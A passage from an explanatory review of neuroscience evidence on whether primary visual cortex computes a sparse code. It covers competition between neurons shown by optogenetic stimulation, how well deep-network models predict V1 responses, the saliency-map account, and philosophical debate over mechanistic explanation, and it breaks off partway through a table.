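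Other evidence on how the animal's state affects sparseness is mixed. Yoshida and Ohki found that 1.5% of neurons responded to a given image in awake mice, fewer than the 2.5% under anaesthesia, but they used different mice and calcium indicators for the two conditions. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* reports that V1 cells responded to fewer image patches, and more strongly, when animals moved their eyes over a picture than when it was flashed at them. So V1 may become sparser during active looking even if waking makes it less sparse.

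### One model, two trends

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) answered the ferret result in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. They trained SAILnet, the network of spiking units that learns from local signals, twice on natural images, changing only its starting state. They also ran Olshausen and Field's published code twice, changing only the strength of its initial random patterns.

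| Model | Starting state | Sparseness during learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAILnet | High firing thresholds, strong inhibition | Falls |
| SAILnet | Lower thresholds, weaker inhibition | Rises |
| Olshausen and Field | Faint patterns | Falls |
| Olshausen and Field | Strong patterns | Rises |

SAILnet's thresholds adjust gradually towards a target firing rate, so a network that starts below its target must become more active, even while its receptive fields improve. Activity also rises in Olshausen and Field's model, where faint patterns need large activities to rebuild an image. The model penalises large activities, so it switches off units that contribute little. As the patterns strengthen, more units contribute enough to outweigh the penalty and become active.

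Both versions of SAILnet ended with similar sparseness and matched macaque receptive fields equally well. The fall in sparseness during ferret development is therefore compatible with an adult V1 that computes a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese conclude that such trends are "not very informative" about what a network is optimising.

V1's starting state can't explain the change seen in adult rats, because their V1 has already finished learning and the change appears when they breathe isoflurane. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that anaesthesia may be a further challenge. They also accept that the growing correlations between neurons in ferrets conflict with the usual arguments for efficient codes. Berkes and colleagues suggest that these correlations arise because V1 combines the image with signals from neighbouring neurons and higher areas to resolve ambiguities. Zylberberg and DeWeese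 reply that such models had not yet explained the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields.

The defence also makes sparse coding harder to test, because if the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall during development, neither result can count for or against it without independent evidence about the starting state. Zhu and Rozell's adjustable sparseness setting caused a similar problem. Physiologists could partly solve this by measuring whether V1 has higher thresholds and stronger inhibition in newly sighted ferrets than in adults, as the version of SAILnet with falling sparseness requires.

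Recordings from very young mice are only indirect evidence. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) analysed activity from before the eyes open and found events in which 80% to 100% of recorded neurons were active together. That doesn't look like an unusually quiet cortex, but the activity was spontaneous, and sparse coding models concern responses to images.

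### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure both V1's activity and how accurately that activity describes the image. Researchers would record many individually identified V1 neurons in an awake animal, show natural images repeatedly, and weaken the inhibition between neurons without changing the signals from the eyes. If V1 computes a sparse code, the added activity should come mainly from neurons whose patterns overlap with those of neurons already active, and it should make the description little or no more accurate. Researchers would also need to estimate the least activity that could match the intact population's accuracy. If the intact V1's activity were well above that minimum, V1 would not be optimising sparseness, even if few of its neurons fired.

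No published experiment appears to have combined these measurements by late 2026. The most relevant recent recordings come from Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded 453 V1 neurons in two macaques, trained a deep network to predict each neuron's responses, and used the predictions for 443 of the neurons to estimate lifetime sparseness over 1.2 million photographs. The neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to not sparse at all, and they describe neurons in the visual cortex as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". They did not test whether the population could have used less activity, and they note that a population response can be sparse even when individual neurons respond to many images.

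Their results also complicate the definition of activity. Many of the less sparse neurons fired steadily when the screen was grey, then faster for some features and more slowly for others, so they can signal a feature by firing less. If sparseness matters because spikes use energy, an experimenter should count spikes. If it matters because few elements should describe each image, the experimenter should measure how far each neuron's firing departs from its baseline, and count a drop as activity too.

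## Whether V1 neurons compete as sparse coding requires

Neuroscientists can now make chosen V1 neurons fire and measure the effect on their neighbours. This tests the mechanism more directly than receptive fields or counts of active neurons, which cannot show whether one neuron's activity lowers another's.

### Which images give the same response

Paiton and colleagues compared models by asking which images drive a unit equally strongly. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The images that drive a unit to, say, half its maximum response form a surface in that space.

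If a unit acts alone, its surfaces of equal response must be flat. It responds to an image x with g(w·x), where w is its filter and g is some curve. Adding a change e to the image makes the response g(w·x + w·e). If e is at right angles to w, then w·e is zero, so the response stays the same however large e is. The surfaces of equal response are therefore flat and at right angles to w. Changing g changes the firing rate on each surface but leaves the surfaces flat.

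Competition can bend them, because a change that doesn't affect a unit's own match may improve a rival's. In the two-pixel camera, the patterns were φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and the threshold was 0.1. Suppose the picture starts as (1, 0) and the second pixel gets brighter. The first unit's match stays at 1 because φ₁ gives that pixel no weight.

| Picture | Unit 1 acting alone | Unit 1 in competition | Unit 2 in competition |
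|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.90 | 0 | 1.15 |

The last image is an exact multiple of φ₂, and unit 1 is silent. To keep unit 1 at 0.9 when the second pixel is at 0.3, the first pixel would have to rise from 1 to about 1.36. The line of equal response therefore bends away from the origin. The less an image resembles the unit's pattern, the stronger it has to be to get the same response.

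Paiton and colleagues trained three networks, each with 256 inputs and 768 units, on a million patches of natural images. A linear autoencoder rebuilt the patches from weighted sums. A sparse autoencoder passed each unit's sum separately through an S-shaped curve. The third network used the locally competitive algorithm, in which units inhibit one another. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters, but the competitive network's units were the most selective for the orientation of a grating. They also mapped the equal-response surfaces of 100 competitive units, using 600 slices through image space for each. The surfaces curved away from the origin in nearly all the slices that mattered for natural images, and more so when the dictionary was more overcomplete.

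In another test, they gave a competitive network and a linear one the same filters and showed both 100,000 natural patches. Fewer patches drove a competitive unit past half its maximum response than drove a linear unit past half of its own, and those patches looked more like the unit's filter. Because the two networks shared filters, the filters can't explain this difference, though the threshold may explain a little of it.

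It is harder to say whether V1 neurons behave this way. Macaque simple cells cover the full range of orientation selectivity, and Paiton and colleagues take this to suggest that some are more selective than a single layer of independent units could be. But they point out that a very elongated filter can be sharply tuned to gratings and still have flat surfaces. Curved surfaces would not single out sparse coding either. Several layers of independent units can also produce them, and they did not test networks in which neurons divide one another's responses. A more direct test is to intervene by changing one neuron's activity and measuring what else changes.

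### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In the competitive network, forcing one unit's activity up should lower the drive to every other unit by that increase times the overlap between the two units' patterns. In the camera, an extra 0.1 of activity in unit 1 would lower the drive to unit 2 by 0.08. There should be no direct effect on units whose patterns don't overlap with the forced unit's pattern.

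In *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, Chettih and Harvey (2019) gave V1 neurons in mice a protein that makes them fire when a laser strikes them, and recorded neighbouring neurons with calcium imaging. The neurons were in layer 2/3, which receives input from layer 4. While an awake mouse watched faint moving gratings, the laser made one excitatory neuron fire about six extra spikes over a quarter of a second. On control trials, the laser hit spots that contained no light-sensitive neuron. They stimulated 518 neurons and measured the effect across 153,689 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a neighbour.

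On average the neighbours fired less, though those within about 70 micrometres tended to fire more. Suppression was strongest at about 110 micrometres. After accounting for distance and for random fluctuations that neurons share, Chettih and Harvey found that neurons suppressed similarly tuned neighbours more than differently tuned ones at every distance they examined. This was also true for similarity in orientation tuning alone, but not in spatial frequency tuning.

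Stimulating one neuron changed another's activity by only about 2% of its usual variation from trial to trial. But the stimulation was also very small, at six spikes in a network where each neuron has thousands of inputs. Chettih and Harvey repeated each pairing 150 to 200 times but estimated that measuring a single pair reliably would take about 2,500 repeats, so the evidence for competition comes from averages over thousands of pairs.

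The effect on the population was also specific to orientation. When the stimulated neuron preferred the orientation on the screen, the other neurons' joint response to that orientation fell by about 2%. A decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from neural activity, became about 2% worse at identifying the orientation from those other neurons. Their joint responses along the dimensions for other orientations did not change significantly. Explaining away should produce this pattern in recordings of the neighbours alone.

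Chettih and Harvey used a small simulation to illustrate the benefit of competition between similarly tuned units. They showed a network two overlaid gratings, at 60° and 120°, which also provide substantial input to units that prefer 90°. With this competition, the network's response was close to the sum of its responses to each grating alone, and the 90° units stayed quiet. With equally strong but untuned inhibition, its activity was a thresholded copy of the blurred input.

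However, the mouse data depart from the prediction at both ends of the similarity scale. Chettih and Harvey also ranked pairs of neurons by how closely their activity matched from moment to moment. Across the middle 95% of pairs, more similar activity went with more suppression. But the most similar pairs excited each other, whereas in the competitive network they would inhibit each other the most. Suppression was strongest between neurons with strongly opposed activity, whereas in the competitive network opposed patterns have a negative overlap, which turns inhibition into excitation.

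These exceptions don't refute sparse coding, because correlated activity is only a rough guide to the overlap between patterns. But they involve the pairs for which sparse coding's prediction should be clearest. Chettih and Harvey speculate that the competitors may be small pools of neurons with strong excitation inside each pool. If so, each element of a sparse code would correspond to a pool, and near-identical neurons could excite each other without harming the code. This wouldn't explain the suppression between opposed neurons. Suppression by dissimilar features also occurs in macaques, where Karantzas and colleagues found that V1 neurons respond least to features that seem unrelated to the ones they prefer.

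### Why similar neurons can excite and suppress each other

Excitatory neurons in mouse V1 connect to each other more often and more strongly when their tuning is similar. Before the stimulation experiments, some neuroscientists inferred from this wiring that similar neurons amplify one another's responses, which is the opposite of competition.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the wiring rule on a much larger scale. Researchers had recorded neurons in V1 and neighbouring higher visual areas of one mouse while it watched videos, then reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue from electron microscope images. Ding and colleagues traced connections from 148 excitatory neurons to 4,811 others. Neurons can connect only where their branches come close together, so the fairest comparison was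 with pairs whose branches passed within five micrometres of each other without forming a synapse. Connected pairs responded to the videos more similarly than these unconnected pairs. The rule held within V1, within the higher areas, and between V1 and the higher areas.

The result for orientation alone was less consistent. Across V1, connected neurons had more similar preferred orientations than the unconnected pairs, but the difference wasn't significant within layer 2/3, where Chettih and Harvey had worked. In that layer, unconnected neurons also preferred similar orientations. Ding and colleagues think this is because the reconstructed piece of V1 happened to contain many neurons that share a preference.

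The equations of sparse coding don't require similar units to excite each other, and training a network for a different goal can produce this excitation. Ding and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 interconnected units to classify images, and similar units became more likely to be connected. Removing those connections reduced accuracy more than removing equally strong connections chosen at random.

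A direct synapse is only one route by which a neuron affects another. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, worked out how the routes add up. Their simplest network has two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons. Extra activity in the first excitatory group raises the second group's activity through their direct connection. It also excites the inhibitory group, which lowers the second group's activity. Let J be the strength of the connections among excitatory neurons, αJ the strength of those from excitatory to inhibitory neurons, and 2J the strength of the inhibition. With all the longer loops included, one unit of extra input to the first group changes the second group's activity by

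[J − 2J²(α − 1)] / [1 + 4J²(α − 1)]

If J is 0.5, the change is +0.5 when α is 1, zero when α is 2 and about −0.17 when α is 3. The direct connection is excitatory and equally strong in all three cases, so whether one group excites or suppresses the other depends on how strongly excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones.

Sadeh and Clopath then simulated 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons, with stronger connections between neurons that had similar receptive fields. Moderately similar neurons suppressed each other and nearly identical ones amplified each other, much as in the mouse. This pattern appeared only when excitatory neurons strongly drove inhibitory neurons with similar fields. Stronger inhibition alone didn't produce it, and neither did broad inhibition. When each excitatory neuron connected to only some of the others, directly connected pairs mostly amplified each other and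 unconnected pairs mostly suppressed each other. That reconciles the two kinds of study, because the pairs singled out in a wiring study are connected, while most pairs in a stimulation experiment have no direct connection.

Sadeh and Clopath were looking for connection strengths that would reproduce Chettih and Harvey's results, so the agreement is not an independent test. But their simulations also make testable predictions. Amplification should appear almost at once, because it needs only one synapse, and suppression should build up afterwards. Suppression should also depend especially strongly on phase, which Chettih and Harvey did not examine.

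### From one neuron to a hundred

If similar neurons excite each other directly and inhibit each other indirectly, the balance might depend on how many neurons are active. In the preprint *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) tested this in 15 awake mice. They stimulated more than 1,000 groups of 1 to 100 excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 while the mice looked at a plain grey screen. The neurons in each group preferred the same orientation. The researchers trained a decoder on responses to real gratings, then applied it to the activity of neurons outside the stimulated group.

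Stimulating one or two neurons moved the decoder's guesses away from the orientation those neurons preferred, while stimulating 10 or more moved them towards it. The result for one or two neurons agrees with Chettih and Harvey's, and it comes from a different laboratory and from mice with no grating in view.

Ogando and colleagues call the effect of large groups "completion", because the network seems to fill in a pattern from part of it. The term could mislead, because the surrounding excitatory neurons fired less on average whatever the size of the group. Large groups mainly suppressed neurons that preferred the orientation at right angles to their own, which left similarly tuned neurons relatively more active. With small groups, average suppression did not depend on tuning. The bias against the group's orientation appeared only after Ogando and colleagues weighted each neuron by how much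 it helped distinguish orientations.

Somatostatin cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, are the best candidates for carrying the inhibition between excitatory neurons. Stimulating groups of excitatory neurons activated these cells, especially those with the same preferred orientation, and larger groups activated them more. Parvalbumin cells, another class of inhibitory neuron, became less active. Ogando and colleagues then stimulated about ten somatostatin cells that shared a preferred orientation, which most strongly suppressed excitatory neurons with the same preference. An active excitatory neuron can therefore suppress similar neurons through somatostatin cells, and this loop could serve the same function as the inhibitory connections in the competitive network.

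Somatostatin cells don't explain the switch from suppression to completion, because their activity kept rising as the groups grew. Ogando and colleagues attribute the switch to direct excitation, which they think is weaker than the inhibition in small groups but grows faster as the groups get larger. Their simulation does switch in this way, but only because they chose connection strengths that produce the switch.

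Sparse coding predicts the effect of small groups but not that of large ones. Inhibition adds up in the competitive network, so a hundred similar units should suppress a similar neighbour far more than one does. A defender could reply that natural images would rarely activate so many similar neurons at once, so the experiment produced activity outside V1's normal range. This reply is more convincing for groups of 100 than for groups of 10. If a natural image activates 1.5% of neurons, as Yoshida and Ohki found in awake mice, it would activate about 21 of the roughly 1,400 neurons that Ogando and colleagues imaged in a session. Those 21 would not all prefer the same orientation, though, so the reply can't be dismissed.

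In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of stimulating a group of neurons depends on how they are arranged in space and which features they prefer, as well as how many are active. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (August 2026) extends the method to recordings from areas around V1. Stimulating similarly tuned V1 neurons produced activity that a decoder trained only on visual responses could classify. This suggests that such groups can evoke something like a visual signal, but it doesn't test whether similar neurons compete.

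In their closest test of explaining away, Ogando and colleagues combined stimulation with real gratings. When they stimulated somatostatin cells that preferred orientations close to the grating's, the decoder's average error fell by about 27%. Activity favouring orientations 45° away decreased, while activity favouring the correct one did not. Stimulating cells with a mismatched preference did not significantly reduce the error. The statistical evidence for the improvement is modest (p = 0.04), but explaining away predicts this pattern, in which close alternatives lose support and the best description keeps it.

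### Competition without a sparseness goal

Competition between similar neurons is not strong evidence for sparse coding, because any system that accurately describes its input as a sum of overlapping patterns needs it. In Olshausen and Field's equations, the inhibition between units comes from the squared error, not the sparseness penalty. Setting the threshold to zero in the two-pixel camera removes the penalty, but the picture (1, 0) still produces an activity of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second. The penalty is essential only when the dictionary is overcomplete.

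Chalk, Masset and colleagues (2017), in *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields*, derived competition without a sparseness penalty. Their model neurons estimate the most likely causes of noisy inputs. In real sensory neurons the noise grows with the signal, so the best estimate depends on the ratio of each input to the value the network currently predicts for it. An input of 10 spikes where the network predicted 5 has a ratio of 2, while an input of 100 where it predicted 95 has a ratio of only 1.05. Both inputs are 5 spikes higher than predicted, but an excess of 5 in 100 could easily be noise. If the noise had a constant size, the network would subtract its predictions from the inputs instead, as the sparse coding network does.

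Experimenters could tell division from subtraction by adding a second stimulus. In Chalk and colleagues' simulations with division, a neuron's tuning curve shifted away from the second stimulus, and physiologists have recorded similar shifts in cat V1. In their subtractive model, the second stimulus weakened the neuron's response but did not change what it was selective for.

In *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks*, Mackwood, Naumann and Sprekeler (2021) modelled a network in which competition arises from a goal nearly opposite to that of sparse coding. The connections to and from inhibitory neurons change to bring every excitatory neuron to the same target firing rate for every stimulus. If this goal were fully met, each excitatory neuron's lifetime sparseness would be 0. Yet after learning, extra activity in one excitatory neuron suppressed similarly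 tuned ones, as in Chettih and Harvey's mice. The inhibitory neurons became well tuned to the stimuli and delivered well-matched inhibition only if both sets of connections could change. Mackwood and colleagues based these neurons on parvalbumin cells, which became less active in Ogando and colleagues' experiments, so this may be the wrong cell type. The model still shows that a rule for stabilising firing rates can produce tuned competition.

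The stimulation experiments therefore count heavily against V1 neurons working as independent filters, at least in layer 2/3 of mice. They also count against a simpler kind of interaction, in which each neuron's response is divided by the total activity around it, because that would suppress similar and dissimilar neighbours alike. They help much less in choosing between sparse coding and other accounts that include tuned competition. The earlier calculation with invented probabilities left out those accounts, so it gave competition only a 10% chance if V1 doesn't infer a sparse code. If that figure were 50%, finding competition would raise the probability of sparse coding to about 63% instead of 90%.

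Testing whether V1 keeps its activity to a minimum requires weakening inhibition, whereas Ogando and colleagues added to it. One way to weaken it would be to silence the somatostatin cells that match a grating. Kevin Sit, one of Ogando's co-authors, is using a system that can activate or silence single somatostatin cells in awake mice to test whether their inhibition is necessary as well as sufficient for enhancing the perception of a stimulus, according to the Warren Alpert Foundation's profile *Kevin Sit, PhD*. The results may be hard to interpret. Cammarata, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that mouse V1 needs somatostatin cells to remain stable when its input is strong or the animal is aroused, so any extra activity after silencing them could come from lost stability rather than lost competition.

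## How much of V1 the models predict, and whether prediction explains

In 2005, after about forty years of recordings, Olshausen and Field estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function remained unexplained.

### Where the 85% comes from

In his 2004 lecture *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimated how much of V1 had been explained by multiplying two fractions. He put the share of V1 neurons that experiments had adequately sampled at about 0.4, and the share of those neurons' response variance that models could explain at 0.3 to 0.4. The product is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves 84% to 88% unexplained.

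An experimenter who records from the cortex with a single electrode finds neurons by their spikes. Olshausen estimated that this method misses 5–10% of neurons because their spikes are small, 5–10% because they don't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap between these groups, he called 40% a generous estimate of the share of neurons the method finds.

The largest of these losses is inferred rather than counted. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that cortical neurons average only about one spike per second, yet many experiments report much higher rates. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution, as Olshausen assumed, and experimenters notice only neurons firing more than once per second, they miss 63% of the population when the true average is 1 spike per second and 22% when it is 4.

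The variance figure is also uncertain because it depends on which variance is counted. A neuron's response varies each time the same film is shown, in ways that no model of the film's effect can predict. Researchers therefore often report how much of the explainable variance a model accounts for, meaning the part that recurs when the stimulus is repeated. If a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 5 recurs, a model that accounts for 2 explains 20% of the total but 40% of the explainable part. Jack Gallant's group reported roughly these two percentages for V1 during simulated natural viewing, though from slightly different models. Using 20% in Olshausen's calculation would leave 92% unexplained.

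The multiplication also assumes that models explain nothing about the unsampled neurons. If models explain those neurons as well as the sampled ones, the unexplained share falls to between 60% and 70%. So the 85% is a rough guess, but most of the variance is unexplained under either assumption.

Olshausen and Field traced the shortfall to five problems:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
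|---|---|---|
| Biased sampling | Single electrodes favour large, active, responsive neurons | Implanted electrodes and arrays that record many neurons |
| Biased stimuli | Spots, bars and gratings may not reveal how a nonlinear system handles natural scenes | Natural scenes, or close approximations |
| Biased theories | Researchers report where a theory fits and seldom where it fails | Theories of how the cortex solves the problems of vision |
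| Interdependence and context | Models treat neurons singly, though most of their input comes from other cortical neurons | Studies of context in natural scenes |
| Ecological deviance | Responses to natural scenes depart from the models' predictions | Models that account for those responses |

No experiment can test every possible image. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey can form 2³⁸⁴ different images, more than 10¹⁰⁰, so every experiment has to assume something about the images it leaves out.

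Olshausen's evidence for the last problem included recordings he made with Jonathan Baker, Shih-Cheng Yen and Charles Gray from anaesthetised cats shown films, including *The Big Lebowski*. They measured each neuron's receptive field with artificial patterns, then used it to predict the neuron's response to the film. For most neurons, the correlation between prediction and response was below 0.5, so the predictions accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in the responses.

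In *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen proposed that much of the unexplained function is inference, in which the brain combines ambiguous images with prior knowledge of the world. Sparse coding was part of that proposal. The unexplained 85% therefore counts against the standard filter models of V1 but is compatible with his own theory.

### Prediction as the test of knowledge

Olshausen also co-wrote the 2005 review by Carandini and colleagues, which held that neuroscientists know what the visual system does only if they can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural ones. By that test, knowledge declined with distance from the eye. Standard models explained about 80% of the variance in the retina, although the test stimuli there were mostly artificial noise. They explained about 35% of the explainable variance in the responses of V1's complex cells to natural stimuli,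 and about 10% in V4, an area further along the pathway.

The eight disagreed about what the gap in V1 meant. David Tolhurst, who wrote the part on simple cells, thought that known corrections to the linear filter might close much of it. In anaesthetised ferrets, the filter alone predicted a simple cell's responses to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73 in the best case. Olshausen replied that the models miss some responses altogether and predict others that never occur, as well as getting the size of responses wrong. He therefore thought a good model would have to include the activity of other neurons. Nobody had yet combined the known nonlinear effects in one model and tested it on natural films, so neither side could settle the matter.

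### What current models predict

Deep networks have since predicted V1 responses considerably better. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena and colleagues (2019) modeled 166 neurons from two monkeys, and their best models explained about half of the explainable variance. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) reached 56% on the same recordings with a network of only two layers before the final readout, and adding more layers didn't help.

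For mice, Du and colleagues made their own recordings, imaging 29,608 neurons in six animals that each saw more than 30,000 natural images. A four-layer network explained 73% of the explainable variance, a two-layer network 71%, and a single linear filter followed by a nonlinear function 31%. An earlier study of other mice had reached 44%. Du and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over that study to more training images and cleaner recordings.

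Models that learn only from images do less well. *A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (2026) tested networks that learn to encode patches of natural images as spike-like counts, an approach related to sparse coding. The paper kept the networks' features fixed and fitted only a weighted sum of them to the neurons in Cadena and colleagues' data.

| Model | Animal | Explainable variance explained |
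|---|---|---|
| Features learned from images alone, with a weighted sum | Macaque | 19–24% |
| Best models in 2019 | Macaque | 50% |
| Two layers fitted to neurons | Macaque | 56% |
| One filter and a curve, fitted to neurons | Mouse | 31% |
| Two layers fitted to neurons | Mouse | 71% |

The top row shows that a theory can produce realistic receptive fields while capturing little of the response. It is not a fair test of whether sparse coding is true, because the other models could adapt their filters to the recordings.

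Olshausen's calculation gives a higher understood share with the newer numbers. If experimenters still sample 40% of macaque neurons, a score of 56% gives an understood share of 22%. In mice, Du and colleagues kept the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably, 49% of those they imaged, and a score of 73% on those gives 36%. These figures are for brief still images, so his complaint about films still stands. They also leave out the variation between repeats. Olshausen cited a finding that ongoing activity in the cortex can account for 80% of a neuron's variance, and a model could score 100% on explainable variance without predicting any of the variance due to that activity.

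### When better prediction adds no explanation

Some gains in prediction come from steps that have nothing to do with how V1 works. The model in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* beat the previous best partly by averaging the outputs of many networks, each trained on a different split of the data. Averaging cancels the networks' individual errors, but the resulting prediction no longer comes from a single network that could serve as an account of V1. The paper suggests that the gain may be analogous to the way populations of neurons pool their signals, but it did not test this.

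Another common method is to train a network on a visual task, then predict each real neuron's responses from a weighted combination of thousands of artificial ones. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) point out that even an untrained network can do fairly well with so many units to combine. On recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons, AlexNet trained to classify photographs was only modestly better than AlexNet with random weights. The gap was clearer when each prediction could use only a few units, and the random network needed hundreds to narrow it.

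On the same recordings, hand-designed filters tuned to orientation and stripe width, with simple- and complex-cell responses built in, predicted V1 substantially better than any of the trained networks. A high score on recognising objects therefore does not indicate how well a network describes V1. This result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, whose networks were trained directly on the neurons' responses. The test images also differed, because Yerxa and colleagues used textures and matched noise.

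A model that predicts well can still help explain V1 if it is simple enough to examine. Du and colleagues fitted a separate small network, or minimodel, to each neuron. The minimodels all shared 16 first-layer filters, and those for macaque neurons needed only about seven second-layer features each. Some neurons respond similarly to different pieces of the same texture. In the minimodels, this tolerance arose mainly at the final step, which pools features across space, rather than gradually from layer to layer. This is a specific hypothesis about V1, but a layer in a fitted network does not necessarily correspond to a stage in the cortex.

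The two-pixel camera shows why. In its competitive network, unit 1 receives inhibition from unit 2. For a picture with pixel values p₁ and p₂, unit 1's final activity works out, apart from rounding, as

a₁ = max(0, p₁ − 0.1 − max(0, 1.33p₂ − 0.04))

where max(0, …) turns negative values into zero. A two-layer network can compute this formula in a single pass, without any inhibition between its output units. One first-layer unit measures the second pixel, and the next layer subtracts the result from the first pixel. For the picture (1, 0.3), both networks give 0.54, and they agree on every other picture too.

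No set of images could therefore distinguish the competitive network from the single-pass one, and both would score 100% on a test of prediction. But forcing unit 2 to be more active lowers the drive to unit 1 in the competitive network and doesn't change it in the single-pass one. The success of two-layer models is therefore equally compatible with the presence or absence of competition in V1.

### A different job for V1

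Even a model with the right parts could leave open what V1 is for. Zhaoping had already doubted that V1's main function is to reduce redundancy. *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* (Zhaoping, 2026) says that V1 contributes to looking mainly by directing the eyes towards whatever stands out.

On this account, V1 forms a saliency map, which represents how strongly each place in the scene attracts attention. The value at each place is the highest response of any V1 neuron there, whatever feature that neuron prefers. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, uses the map to direct the eyes. Neurons with similar preferences suppress one another, so in a field of vertical bars each bar's response is weakened by its neighbours. A single tilted bar escapes most of this suppression, so it evokes the strongest response and draws the gaze.

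Several experiments support the account. Monkeys searching for such a bar looked at it sooner when V1's first response to it, 40 to 60 milliseconds after it appeared, was stronger. For weeks after V1 was destroyed on one side, monkeys could not direct their eyes to a spot of light in the affected half of the visual field, although they could still make eye movements from memory. Inactivating the relay that carries signals from the eyes to V1 also silenced visual responses in the superior colliculus, even though the colliculus has its own input from the retina.

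The most distinctive test shows one item to one eye and the remaining items to the other. People can't tell which eye receives an image, so the odd item looks no different to them, but it still attracts their gaze. V1 is the only cortical area where a substantial share of neurons are driven by one eye alone, so it is the likely source of the effect. A theory of efficient image description gives no obvious reason to expect this effect.

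A 2017 study found evidence against the idea that V1 supplies saliency signals to the superior colliculus. In monkeys, the signals appeared in the superior colliculus after about 65 milliseconds and in V1 only after about 139. Zhaoping calls for replications to resolve the conflict. A human brain-imaging study that Zhaoping co-authored, described in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Study Uncovers Cortical Microcircuit Mechanism of Human Saliency Map* (2025), supports a cortical source.

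The saliency account and sparse coding can both be true, since a response can describe part of an image and also attract the eyes. Sparse coding needs suppression between similarly tuned neurons for explaining away, but the same suppression also makes an odd bar stand out, so evidence of this competition does little to show which purpose it serves. Even in Zhaoping's account, V1 does more than guide gaze. It also contributes to recognition by supplying extra detail in response to feedback from later areas.

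### Whether an explanation needs a map of the parts

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether an account of V1's purpose could explain its activity without describing its circuits. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, say that a model explains only if it maps onto a mechanism, and otherwise only describes. The model's variables must correspond to parts of the system, their activities or their properties, and the mathematical relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The map can be incomplete and idealised.

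Their best argument, which concerns control, is that only a model with the right parts and connections can predict what will happen when one of them changes or fails. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle doesn't bring rain. Similarly, the single-pass formula perfectly predicts unit 1's response to every picture but gets it wrong when somebody stimulates unit 2. Kaplan and Craver apply the requirement to a standard formula for the round receptive fields of the early visual system, which fits the data well but doesn't identify the cells and connections that produce those fields. The Gabor function fails the requirement for the same reason.

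Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, replies that some good explanations answer a different question, which is why a system performs one computation and not another. Efficient coding explanations answer it by showing what the computation achieves given the system's inputs and limits. Chirimuuta and Gold had mentioned one such reason, that a Gabor filter minimizes the combined uncertainty about where a pattern lies and how fine its stripes are. That reason would hold whether neurons or transistors did the filtering.

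Her strongest case is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the activity of others around it. Similar arithmetic describes responses in many brain areas and species, but the biological mechanism varies. Tolhurst noted in the 2005 review that proponents of normalisation in V1 had replaced the mechanism they first suggested with a very different one, while the arithmetic hardly changed. If the computation stays the same while the mechanism differs, describing the mechanism in one animal can't explain why the computation is so common. Carandini and colleagues also separated what a neuron computes from how it does so, and suggested that models of what it computes need not match the anatomy.

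Chirimuuta's argument and Kaplan and Craver's are both sound for the questions they address. Efficient coding supports claims about what would have happened under other conditions, such as a different collection of images or a kitten reared with stripes. Chirimuuta's argument shows that an efficient coding account could explain V1 without a wiring diagram, but leaves open whether efficiency is the actual reason V1 codes images as it does. That is disputed, because oriented filters remove little more redundancy than simpler ones do, and saliency is another purpose that could account for some of the same facts. Even if efficiency is the reason, knowing that wouldn't tell us what happens when an experimenter silences a particular cell. It is hard to see how to predict that without a model whose parts correspond to the mechanism, as Kaplan and Craver require.

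### From representation to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, break the process of inferring a mechanism into smaller inferences. They write mainly for researchers who study the insides of AI models, but draw on the history of neuroscience because neuroscientists faced the same difficulties earlier.

Information can be present in a system without the system using it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Changing a part and seeing an effect shows that the part matters causally, but not what it does. To establish its role, researchers have to name an operation and predict which quantities should change and when, and which should stay the same. They then have to find out how the roles depend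 on one another, which Hu and colleagues call organisation.

The evidence on V1 thins out along this path:

| Claim | Evidence in V1 |
|---|---|
| Represented | Decoders can identify orientations and images from V1 activity |
| Used | Strong for guiding gaze; no experiment shows that later areas rely on the code being sparse |
| Causally relevant | Stimulating one neuron changes the activity of others |
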